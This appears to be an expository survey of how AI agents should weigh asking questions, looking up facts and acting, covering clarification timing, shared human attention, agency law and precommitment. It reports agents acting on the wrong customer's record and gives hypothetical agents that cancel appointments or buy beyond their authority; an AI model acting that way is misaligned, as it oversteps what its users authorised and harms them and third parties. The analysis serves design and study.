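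The utilities are harder to check. Few users could say that a wrong ticket is worth −20, though they might know whether they would answer thirty quick questions to avoid one. A fixed rule doesn't avoid the problem because, as Horvitz notes, a threshold set directly still implies a judgment about utilities. "Always ask below 90%" implies that a mistake is ten times as bad as a question, for every kind of booking. The numbers in an explicit calculation may be wrong, but a user or developer can see them and object.

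### Checks that don't depend on the odds

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* raises a different objection. Under its standard for licensed actions, an agent must look or ask no matter how unlikely a mistake is, unless it can tell the user while the action can still be undone. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, and a search finds two matches but displays only one. The agent should open the other reservation or ask which one the user means, rather than estimate the odds that the displayed one is correct.

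The researchers tested 36 older agents on tasks like this. When only one record matched, the agents acted in 80% of runs. When the search results showed one record and indicated there was a second, they acted in 54%, and when the results showed both, they acted in 20%. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record when the results indicated there was one, and then never acted. But when the results showed only the first match, with no sign of another, these models acted in more than 90% of runs.

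The agent could not fix that last case by any calculation. A proof shows that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there are one or two matching records, then before asking a question it will act equally often in both situations. It might know how common shared names are in general, but not which customers share one.

A value-of-information calculation usually supports looking, too. If the effort of opening a record is rated 0.01 and the harm of cancelling a stranger's flight is rated 500, the agent should open the record unless the chance of a mistake is below one in 50,000. The two approaches disagree when looking can't settle the matter and the agent would have to ask. Suppose the burden of a question is rated 1 and the chance of cancelling the wrong person's flight is one in 1,000. Asking would prevent an expected harm of only 0.5, so by this calculation the agent shouldn't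 ask. Over a million cancellations, the agent would cancel about a thousand strangers' flights to spare users a million questions.

Skipping the questions causes less trouble overall, but the strangers suffer from the mistakes while the users get the convenience. That seems a good reason for a check regardless of the odds. Overconfidence is another, since an agent that estimates the chance of a mistake at one in 1,000 may be badly wrong.

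Such a check can still make agents too cautious. An instruction to do only what the user's words authorised cut the older agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9% when the search mentioned a second record, but it also made most of them much less likely to act when there was only one record.

Changing the search tool worked better. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a retail test. When the search returned that customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A different search tool withheld both accounts until the user gave a street address that matched one of them. When users knew their address and gave it truthfully, this tool prevented all changes to the wrong account, and the older agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer matched.

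Always checking is harder to justify when a mistake would affect only the user. If an agent is 99% sure the user wants Heathrow, and its estimates have proved reliable, asking is worth only 0.3, even for the non-refundable ticket. Many users would probably rather take that risk than answer the question every time they fly.

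## When to ask, and how agents share one person's attention

The calculations so far give a question the same value no matter when the agent asks it. That is reasonable for a short task like booking a flight, but some tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, and a wrong assumption near the start can spoil much of what follows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. The user could have said which quarters they meant just as easily at action 2, and the agent wouldn't have had to rebuild the table.

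Asking about everything at the start also has drawbacks, because the agent may ask about things it would have found out a few steps later. *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists interruption, delay, and loss of trust among the drawbacks of asking too many questions.

### How quickly an answer loses value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* starts from an upper limit on the value of a late answer. If an answer would be worth *V* at the start, and a share *C* of the work already depends on a guess, the answer is now worth at most *V*(1 − *C*). This assumes that the agent can't undo that work, which is true of a sent email but not of a draft. The researchers expected *C* to rise fastest when the agent was guessing about the goal, since the goal affects almost every step.

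They tested this on 84 tasks from *LHAW*, each of which lacked information of at least one of these kinds:

- **Goal:** what the user wants, such as a CSV file instead of a JSON one.
- **Input:** where to find the data.
- **Constraint:** a rule the result must follow, such as giving all figures in thousands.
- **Context:** background knowledge.

The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers sent them the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions an agent usually took with full instructions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all three sets of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

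| Missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, code repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

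On the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30%, the information had lost about three-quarters of its benefit, and by 70% it was useless. The researchers conclude that agents should check the goal within their first few actions but can leave questions about inputs until about halfway. The evidence for waiting is weak, however, because learning about an input at 30% or 50% on the same tasks raised success by only three percentage points over never learning it.

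The paper also states that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On the tool-use tasks, this was true of clarifications about inputs given at the 90% point, but on code repair, late information about goals, inputs and constraints was always better than none. The samples were small, with 18 to 31 combinations of task and model in each row, and context had even fewer, too few to draw conclusions. A third set of tasks, office work in a simulated company, was so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

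Late answers also waste work. On the office tasks, a fully informed agent would have skipped 22% of the actions taken before an answer that came 90% of the way through, but none of those taken before an answer that came 10% of the way through. Some of the skipped actions may still have been useful, such as looking through a database to see what it contained.

In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, the models could ask questions on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. So the models that asked usually did so too late to avoid much of the wasted work.

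### Asking before starting

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) compared two ways of handling questions on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs. In one, the agent asked a simulated client all its questions first and then wrote the software without further help. In the other, it could switch between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects when it finished its questions first and 26% when it could ask throughout. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%, respectively.

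This is surprising, because an agent that can ask at any time could still ask all its questions before starting. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. Agents that asked throughout were also worse at answering questions about what the client wanted, which supports this explanation. The two models were the cheapest of the nine in the study, so stronger ones might better handle answers that arrive during the work.

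Agents that asked first had fully learned, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they stopped asking, depending on which of the nine models they used. With complete requirements from the start, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% of the projects. When the original clients and freelancers talked, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients had left out of their request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This suggests that an early round of questions can uncover most of what is missing, but not all of it.

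### Searching, asking and carrying on

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models the choice between looking for a missing fact and asking about it. A manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase. An agent might not know the longest delivery time the manager will accept, and the records of earlier orders may or may not show it. In each period, the agent can search those records or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question and continue searching or working while it waits. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

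The model includes four costs:

- a delay cost for every period in which a task is unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks;
- a cost for each search;
- a cost for each question sent, because it interrupts the manager;
- a cost for each answer, because it takes the manager's time.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

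*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ]

Suppose *p* is 60% and *α* is 50%. Out of 100 such tasks, 60 have an answer in the records, and the first search finds 30 of them, so its chance of success is 30%. That leaves 70 tasks, 30 of which still have an answer in the records. A second search would find 15 of those, so after one failure the chance is 15/70, or 21%. After two failures it is 7.5/55, or 14%.

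For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, each a number of failed searches. At one threshold, the agent should stop searching and ask. The other applies after it has asked, and determines when it should give up searching and simply wait. While the manager is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where *η* is the cost of an answer, *w* the cost of one period's delay, *a* the chance that the manager is available in a given period, and *c* the cost of a search. A successful search saves the manager from answering and saves an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *η* and *w* are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed.

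The threshold for asking also depends on the penalty assigned to interrupting the manager. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. Once the agent has sent the question, it has already interrupted the manager, so the penalty no longer affects whether it should keep searching.

An agent that still has other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask. In fact, it can have more. Suppose one search is enough to establish whether the answer is in the records, and there is a 50% chance that it is. An interruption, an answer and a period's delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The expected total costs are then:

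| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work may as well search. If it still has prices to compare, searching delays that work, whereas the manager can answer a question while the agent keeps comparing. When the researchers allowed repeated searches, adding one more period of work increased the number of answers the best policy needed from the manager in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

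The cost of 3.55 depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question. If the manager turns out to be unavailable, the agent searches the records and cancels its question if it finds the answer. Without that option, it should search first, at a cost of 3.60. Withdrawal lowers the total cost, but because the agent asks sooner, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The researchers conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention. That is fair, but the saving here is only 0.05, and if an interruption cost 1.2 instead of 1, the agent should search first.

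### When several agents need the same person

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers said that errors and requests for clarification needed their immediate attention, but these were the signals they most consistently missed. They would return to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. Long and colleagues then built a tool that helped developers plan the work, kept a record of each session and showed which agents needed a reply. In a test with 16 developers on short coding tasks, the tool raised their rate of completing work by 63%, although they didn't feel significantly more in control.

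*When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that when several questions are waiting for a person, no score calculated from each task separately always gives the best order for answering them. Such a score might be based on how urgent the task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, with the person answering the highest-scoring question first.

Suppose a manager is always available and has agents buying laptops and desks. Each period of delay costs 4 for the laptops and 1 for the desks. The records have a 75% chance of settling the laptop question and a 10% chance of settling the desk question. The manager should answer the laptop question first, because the expected total cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 if the manager starts with the desks.

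Now add an agent buying lamps, with a delay cost of 0.5 and no chance of finding its answer in the records. Starting with the laptops would cost 7.65, and starting with the desks would cost 7.36. If the manager answers about the laptops first, the other two agents will probably both still need answers. If the manager starts with the desks, the laptop agent will probably find its own answer, and the manager can turn to the lamps. The laptop and desk tasks haven't changed, so a score based on each task alone can't give the right order in both cases.

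Such reversals are rare. Of 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, only 2% had a third task that changed which of the other two the manager should answer first. A simple ranking will therefore often be good enough for someone with three agents.

### Putting a price on attention

The researchers' alternative, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, considers tasks two at a time. It works as follows:

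1. For each task, calculate the lowest expected cost if it had the manager to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, calculate the lowest expected cost if they shared the manager, then subtract their separate costs. The difference is the price of sharing attention.
3. Estimate the cost of finishing everything by adding up the separate costs and the prices for all the pairs.
4. In each period, choose the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Then see what happens and repeat.

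Suppose two agents have no other work and only the manager, who is available half the time, can answer their questions. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 on the other. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager loses 2 units on average. An agent that counts this loss when deciding whether to ask takes into account that finding its own answer also frees the manager for everyone else.

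The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed, it is within a factor of two of optimal. While searches can still succeed, the researchers can check how close it is to optimal in a particular case, but they have no general guarantee.

They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. On average it cost 0.07% more than the optimum, and at worst 1.87% more. It saved an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order.

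Those three rules are crude, however. The policy saved only 1.1% compared with a version of itself that left out the prices for pairs. Most of the benefit in these small sets therefore came from choosing sensibly between searching, working and asking for each task, rather than from accounting for shared attention. In a separate simulation, the prices mattered more as the number of tasks grew, saving 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

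The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchases, with a scripted manager. Each agent had to compare four suppliers and choose the cheapest one that met an unstated delivery limit. A search gave it six documents, including drafts, outdated versions and requirements for other purchases. The agents chose correctly in all 640 purchases and always recognised whether a search had found the real limit.

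When the manager was available in only a quarter of periods and searches were expensive, the policy saved 11% on average compared with the version without prices. Individual results varied widely, since each setting had only ten sets of purchases, but the researchers' calculations predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the policy never searched and did exactly the same as always asking.

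The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the agent never acts on a guess. It therefore excludes cases where the agent could act first and tell the user afterward, such as buying a refundable ticket. It also assumes that the system has accurate estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When the researchers made the policy underestimate availability by 20 percentage points, its average gap from the optimum rose from 0.10% to 0.74%, and its worst gap rose to about 10%. The version without prices did better in that test, so a system that lacks accurate information about its user's habits may gain nothing from the more elaborate method.

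### Looking first, working while waiting and grouping questions

Searching before asking can help an assistant ask a better question, or make the question unnecessary. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, gave models research questions containing descriptions that were wrong or fitted more than one answer. Models got past 93% of the ambiguous steps when they searched and then asked the user, 57% when they guessed straight away, and 52% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of asking, because the simulated user always had a clue that settled the matter and the models chose their own approach at each step. Still, more searching clearly wasn't a good substitute for asking what the user meant.

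Agents also ask questions they could answer by rereading the request. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, 53% of the 609 questions were about something the user had already stated, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. In one case, an agent asked four simulated users which year they meant. They answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. An agent that had looked at the site first could have asked whether 2024 would do.

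While an agent waits for an answer, it can do any work that doesn't depend on that answer. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, lets other operations continue while an agent waits for a reply. For example, it can retrieve a user's history while a request for confirmation is pending, but any action that needs the user's consent has to wait. An agent that has asked permission to buy a £310 plane ticket can compare hotels in the meantime, as long as it doesn't book one that would be useless without the flight.

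The model of the purchasing manager applies a separate penalty to each interruption, so it can't show the benefit of asking several questions together, which may be large. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If recovery takes ten minutes and each answer takes one, three separate questions take 33 minutes of a developer's time, while three questions in one message take 13.

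Collecting questions also delays them, which isn't worthwhile if the agent has nothing else to do or if one of the questions is about the goal. The instructions in *SWE-Clar* allow agents to group closely related questions but not to open with a generic questionnaire about the whole project. An agent planning a week of client meetings in London could first check the calendar, then ask in one message which clients matter most and what the budget is. It could look up flights while it waits and save a question about hotel breakfasts until the user replies.

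## Permission and the degrees of delegated authority

An agent that asks good questions at the right time can learn every fact about a trip and still lack permission to buy the ticket. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives similar cases from office work. A legal assistant may draft a correct clause but lack the authority to send it, and a security agent may identify a compromised computer but lack the authority to delete its data. An agent can't gain this authority by thinking longer, although doing so can improve a weak answer.

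### What counts as permission

Courts have long had to decide what human agents were allowed to do. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to do so. That belief has to rest on something the principal has said or done, so a correct guess about what the principal would like is not enough.

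Actual authority extends beyond the literal request. Under the Institute's rule on scope, reproduced in the legal teaching collection Open Casebook, it includes acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a US case in which an agent's authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant also covered arranging their housing and transport. By the same reasoning, an agent told to book a flight can enter the user's passport details, because the airline won't issue a ticket without them. Booking a hotel is harder to justify, since the user can fly without one.

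If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in a particular way, it should follow that meaning, even if it is odd. For example, if a user calls Luton "London", the agent should book Luton. If the agent knows of no such usage, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would.

Authority can also end before the task does. The American Law Institute says it ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An agent that finds an email cancelling the meeting just before it pays should therefore not buy the ticket, even though the user never withdrew the request. If the principal does withdraw authority, the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. This is a problem for software because an agent that checks for messages only between tasks might buy a ticket several minutes after its user typed "stop."

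Kolt expects that AI agents will have to interpret instructions and use discretion, as human agents do, because no instruction is complete. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to act under the principal's control. The legal rules may therefore be more useful as a model for designing assistants than as a list of duties they owe.

The law sometimes recognises agency without consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, which arises only in narrow circumstances. An assistant that can reach its user within seconds could rarely justify relying on necessity.

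### Scope, stakes, reversibility and other people

Suppose an agent booking the London flight notices a clash with a dentist's appointment and cancels the appointment. The user might well have done the same, but "Book me a flight" didn't cover that. Even the scope of a single instruction is often unclear. *Toward a Science of Intent* observes that "Notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval for it. An agent that isn't sure which the user meant can usually draft the message safely.

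High stakes make asking a question more valuable, as the earlier calculations showed, and they also affect what the user has authorised. If flights to London normally cost about £140, a reasonable person would take "Book me a flight" to cover one at £160 but not one at £1,400. The user didn't set a limit because they didn't think they needed one. An agent could be certain which flight the user would prefer and still have good reason to doubt that the request covers it. The same applies when the stakes aren't financial, such as when arranging assistance at the airport would mean giving a travel site the user's medical history.

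Reversibility matters because it lets the user object afterwards. If an agent puts a fare on hold and tells the user, they can release it and lose almost nothing. But actions can often be only partly undone. An agent can delete a calendar invitation, but it can't undo the conclusions colleagues drew from seeing it. Reading a private message changes nothing visible, yet the agent can't restore the user's privacy afterwards. An action that is easy to undo may also still be unauthorised, just as someone who borrows a neighbour's car without asking oversteps even if they return it with a full tank.

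Effects on other people are a separate reason to ask, because users can accept risks to their own money but not to other people's. Others also rely on what an agent does in the user's name. A colleague who receives a blunt email will blame the user, and a correction may not repair the relationship.

The law protects outsiders through apparent authority, which can bind a principal to something they never authorised. It exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose a user has let an assistant order supplies for months, then privately tells it not to spend more than £500. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit may be able to hold the user to a £900 order. Even cancelling the assistant's authority wouldn't protect the user by itself, since apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the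 assistant still has authority.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a technical remedy that would let outsiders automatically check what the user authorised. With it, the supplier could have seen the £500 limit before accepting the order. This would work well for amounts and dates, but a colleague couldn't use it to find out whether the user meant to be so blunt.

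A later section reports how far current agents take these features into account.

### From advice to silent action

An agent's authority can fall between advising and full control. The engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out ten levels of automation in 2000. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts while ignoring the human. For an assistant, five degrees of authority cover most of the important distinctions.

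| Degree of authority | What the agent tells the user | If the user says nothing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | "The 6 p.m. flight looks best." | No ticket | 2–4 |
| Propose and wait | "Shall I book the 6 p.m.?" | No ticket | 5 |
| Act unless vetoed | "I'll book the 6 p.m. at noon unless you object." | The agent buys the ticket | 6 |
| Act and report | "I've booked the 6 p.m." | The ticket stands | 7 |
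| Act silently | Nothing, unless the user asks or the agent sees a reason to mention it | The ticket stands, and the user may first see it on a bank statement | 8–10 |

According to an aviation report by the US research organisation MITRE, Parasuraman and his colleagues also divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An agent can have a different degree of authority for each. It might search travel sites and compare fares without reporting each step, but propose a flight and wait for approval before paying. A single setting such as "Let the assistant handle travel" does not show these differences.

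Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. For example, an assistant could buy all of a user's train tickets automatically while giving them a spending limit, a clear record and a button that cancels any booking. That user might have more control than one who must approve every ticket but never sees the alternatives. The five degrees are still useful for describing a single action, but they don't measure how much control a user has overall.

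*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* lists passing on information among an agent's duties to the principal. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires an agent to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed. These duties are a good reason for an assistant to report its actions by default rather than act silently. But ordinary diligence presumably doesn't require a message about every ream of printer paper, and a weekly summary of small purchases would be easier to read. If a report has to give the user a chance to object, it must arrive while they can still return the paper or cancel the ticket.

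### When a veto protects the user

The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein describe a default as a delegation with a veto. An employer that enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out has chosen for them, but they can overrule the choice. An assistant that will book a flight at noon unless the user objects has the same kind of authority.

How much the user's silence means depends on whether they would have spoken up. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the user wants a certain non-refundable ticket. At nine it announces that it will buy the ticket at noon. Out of 100 such cases, the user wants the ticket in 90 and doesn't in ten. If they read 60% of these messages in time, and always object when they should, they will stop six of the ten unwanted purchases. In the other 94 cases the agent hears nothing, and the user wants the ticket in 90 of them, or 96%. In general, if *w*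 is the chance that the user wants the purchase and *r* the chance that they read the message in time, the chance that they want it, given their silence, is

*w* / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

In this example, the agent starts out 90% sure that the user wants the purchase and gives them a chance to veto it. If the user reads 95% of messages in time and doesn't object, the agent can be 99% sure. It stays at 90% if the user is on a plane with their phone off. Under the rule in the earlier section, an agent needs to be about 97% sure when an unwanted purchase is 30 times as bad as a question. A chance to veto is therefore enough here for a user who reads nearly every message in time, but not for one who reads 60%.

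The calculation counts every message that is read as understood, which is optimistic. A veto protects people only if they have time to see the message, can tell what will happen and can stop it easily. If an agent sends a message at 2 a.m. with a 6 a.m. deadline, the user will probably be asleep and unable to object. Frequent notices also weaken the protection, because someone who gets thirty a day will read a smaller share of them. Vetoes are best kept for actions that are unusual enough to notice but where an occasional mistake is tolerable, such as moving a weekly grocery delivery. If an action is irreversible or would affect other people badly, the agent shouldn't act when the user doesn't reply.

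Actual authority depends on what the principal has said or done, so silence alone is a weak basis for it. The agent has a much stronger basis if the user has said, "If I haven't replied by noon, go ahead." The next section considers such instructions.

### Setting a boundary in advance

An agent may act alone inside the delegation envelope that *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes, as an earlier section explained. The envelope's four conditions concern what the user is asking for, what evidence the agent may use, what method it may follow and whose authority it has. For an action of severity *R*, the requirement is

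Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*)

where α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises.

The paper's main example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent has to identify the traveller and the new meeting time, apply the current travel policy, and use flight information less than 15 minutes old. It can act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it may put a fare on hold and draft a notification. It should ask when the increase is close to the cap, and it must not change an international itinerary without approval. An agent that used last year's travel policy would have failed even if it found the ideal flight and that flight happened to be allowed.

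Requiring all four conditions is stricter than it looks. If the conditions are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. To be 99% sure of all four, the agent would have to be about 99.7% sure of each. Agents that report a single overall confidence could easily miss how sure they need to be of each condition.

The paper doesn't say how to choose α. One option is to use the rule for error thresholds from the earlier section, which sets α at 99% if acting without authority is 100 times as bad as asking, and at 80% if it is five times as bad. The agent must then estimate the chance that the user *has* authorised the action, which may be much lower than the chance that they would agree if asked.

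A sequence of actions can exceed the envelope even when each action is within it. The paper's example is a company that lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. Spending limits have the same weakness, as with the earlier agent that made five £190 purchases under a £200 limit. The envelope therefore needs rules about whole sequences, such as a limit on total weekly spending. The paper also proposes measuring how much the envelope changes when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. If "same cabin" and "don't change the class of travel" lead to different permissions, the user can't rely on either wording.

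The paper presents a framework but no experiment, and it uses "authorised" to mean only that an action complies with the policy. If a company's travel policy is foolish, the envelope will reproduce its flaws.

### Delegating to an agent with different aims

Even within its authority, an agent makes choices the user may not share. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a criterion for when delegating is still worthwhile. It considers bets that someone can accept or reject. *L* is the expected loss from mistakes, which include accepting bad bets and rejecting good ones, with each mistake weighted by its size and probability. If the person and the agent face the same bets, the person should delegate when

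*L*(agent) ≤ *L*(person)

The agent can therefore make some choices the person dislikes, as long as it avoids enough other mistakes.

In the paper's example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she will open it if she decides alone. Bob can look in another box first, which rules out one of the three values. If he had the same aims as Alice, he would leave her box closed only after ruling out the 8, and she would get 2.33 on average.

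But Bob is equally likely to value opening a box 4 more than Alice does or 3 less. If he values it more, he opens every box, so his information is useless and she gets 2. If he values it less, he opens a box only after ruling out the −5, and she gets 1.83. Her average from delegating is 1.92, and she should decide for herself.

A smaller difference would do no harm. If the value Bob placed on opening a box differed from Alice's by less than 1, he would make the choices she would want, and delegating would be worth the full 2.33. Similarly, an assistant with a slight preference for one airline will still book the right flight when that flight is much better than the others. Its preference matters when two flights are about equally good, and then the user usually loses little.

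An agent's reach, meaning the options available to it, can matter more than its aims. In another example, Alice and Bob agree about everything, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.90, so she could pay him a fee of 1 each time and still do better by delegating. When reach differs, the criterion compares *L* minus the gains from good choices. Greater reach can also make delegation worse if the extra options are bad. A payment card gives an agent access to cheap fares that sell out in minutes, but also to expensive mistakes. A £200 limit on the card prevents the worst mistakes and keeps most of the cheap fares available.

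The criterion is for the person deciding whether to delegate. An agent that calculates that its user would be better off letting it decide has a good argument to offer the user, but still has no authority to decide. The calculation also assumes that the user knows how the agent's aims might differ from their own and how likely each difference is, which few users know about their assistant.

### Deciding in name only

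A user who approves every purchase keeps formal authority (the right to decide) but may have little real authority (effective control). Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how this happens. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn about possible projects. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, the subordinate effectively makes the decision, because she accepts his proposal rather than overrule him and risk choosing something worse.

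The same model can describe a user and an assistant. Let *u* be the chance that the user knows enough to choose a flight, and *a* the chance that the assistant does. The assistant has real authority in a share (1 − *u*)*a* of cases. If the best flight is worth *B* to the user, and the assistant's favourite is worth a fraction *s* of that on average, the user can expect

*uB* + (1 − *u*)*asB* − the effort of becoming informed

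Suppose *B* is 100, *u* is 20%, *a* is 90% and *s* is 0.8. The assistant then decides in 72% of cases, although the user approves every booking, and the user gets 77.6 before subtracting their effort. If they looked into flights more often and raised *u* to 50%, they would get 86, and the assistant would decide in 45% of cases. The extra research is worthwhile only if the added effort is less than 8.4. If *s* were 0.98, the same research would add only about 3.5. So approving bookings without checking them can be sensible, especially if the assistant's aims are close to the user's, but those approvals aren't independent checks.

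Aghion and Tirole find that bosses lose real authority when they are overloaded or must decide urgently. They mention external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished. A user who first hears about a trip four minutes before the fare expires is in a similar position. An assistant that asked earlier whether the trip was worth making would have left the user more of the decision.

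Their main argument for giving up formal authority applies less well to AI. Employees may put less effort into finding good projects if the boss can overrule them, but an assistant presumably searches just as hard either way. Users therefore have less to gain by giving up the right to overrule it, though using that right still takes their attention.

Some of the authority may belong to the company that made the assistant. *Behavioural feasible set* describes "stacked delegation," in which an organisation delegates judgment to an AI system whose limits the vendor has already set. The paper used two-option business scenarios to compare versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that gives a model its developer's values. The version with this training was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the scenario supplied a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial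 models were at least as rigid. A manager who asks such a system to reconsider may get the same recommendation again and take this as confirmation.

Agency law partly addresses conflicts of interest by barring agents from profiting from their position at the principal's expense, or dealing on behalf of the other side, without the principal's consent. Under the American Law Institute's rule, consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the material facts it knows or should know, except those the principal already knows or doesn't want to hear. Suppose a travel agent takes a commission from an airline and asks, "Shall I book the £140 flight to Heathrow?" A client who says yes without knowing about the commission hasn't validly consented to it. An AI assistant whose developer earns money from bookings could meet the same standard by adding, "We get £12 if you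 take this one, and there's a £125 flight that pays us nothing."

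## Standing instructions and binding oneself in advance

A user who tells an assistant, "If I haven't replied by noon, go ahead," decides in advance what their silence will mean. "Buy refundable fares under £300 without asking" is a standing permission that saves the user from approving each fare. People also give instructions because they expect to want the wrong thing later. Someone who says, "Don't let me order anything after midnight," is making a precommitment, a deliberate limit on their own later choices.

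The difference matters when the user changes their mind. If they say, "Ask me about fares from now on," the assistant should start asking at once, because the permission was only a convenience. But if they say at 12:40 a.m., "Forget the midnight rule and order the headphones," and the assistant obeys, the rule has achieved nothing.

### Telling a permission from a precommitment

The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrates the difference with two travellers who each expect to want to watch a film tonight. The first does what people normally do and makes sure the hotel room has a television, so that the later preference can be satisfied. The second asks for a room without one in order to frustrate that preference.

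An assistant can't always tell whether a standing instruction is an ordinary preference or the user's attempt to bind themselves in advance. "No television, please" could come from someone trying to watch less or from someone who never watches. The easiest solution is to ask once, when the user gives the instruction and before temptation arises: "If you tell me to ignore this later, should I?" If the user never said, the assistant should assume that they can cancel the instruction at any time, since otherwise it might hold them to a casual remark.

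Precommitments also need stricter wording than standing permissions. A standing permission works well as a presumption that the assistant drops when something unusual comes up. But a presumption would let a former smoker argue every night that tonight is special. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe a smoker who adopts a flat ban that rules out even a single cigarette late at night. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, Schelling (1984) likewise recommends "bright lines and clear definitions" and no exceptions. "Nothing after midnight" is therefore a better rule than "nothing silly late at night."

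### Why Ulysses needed ropes

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore him if he begs them to let him go. Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to analyse precommitment.

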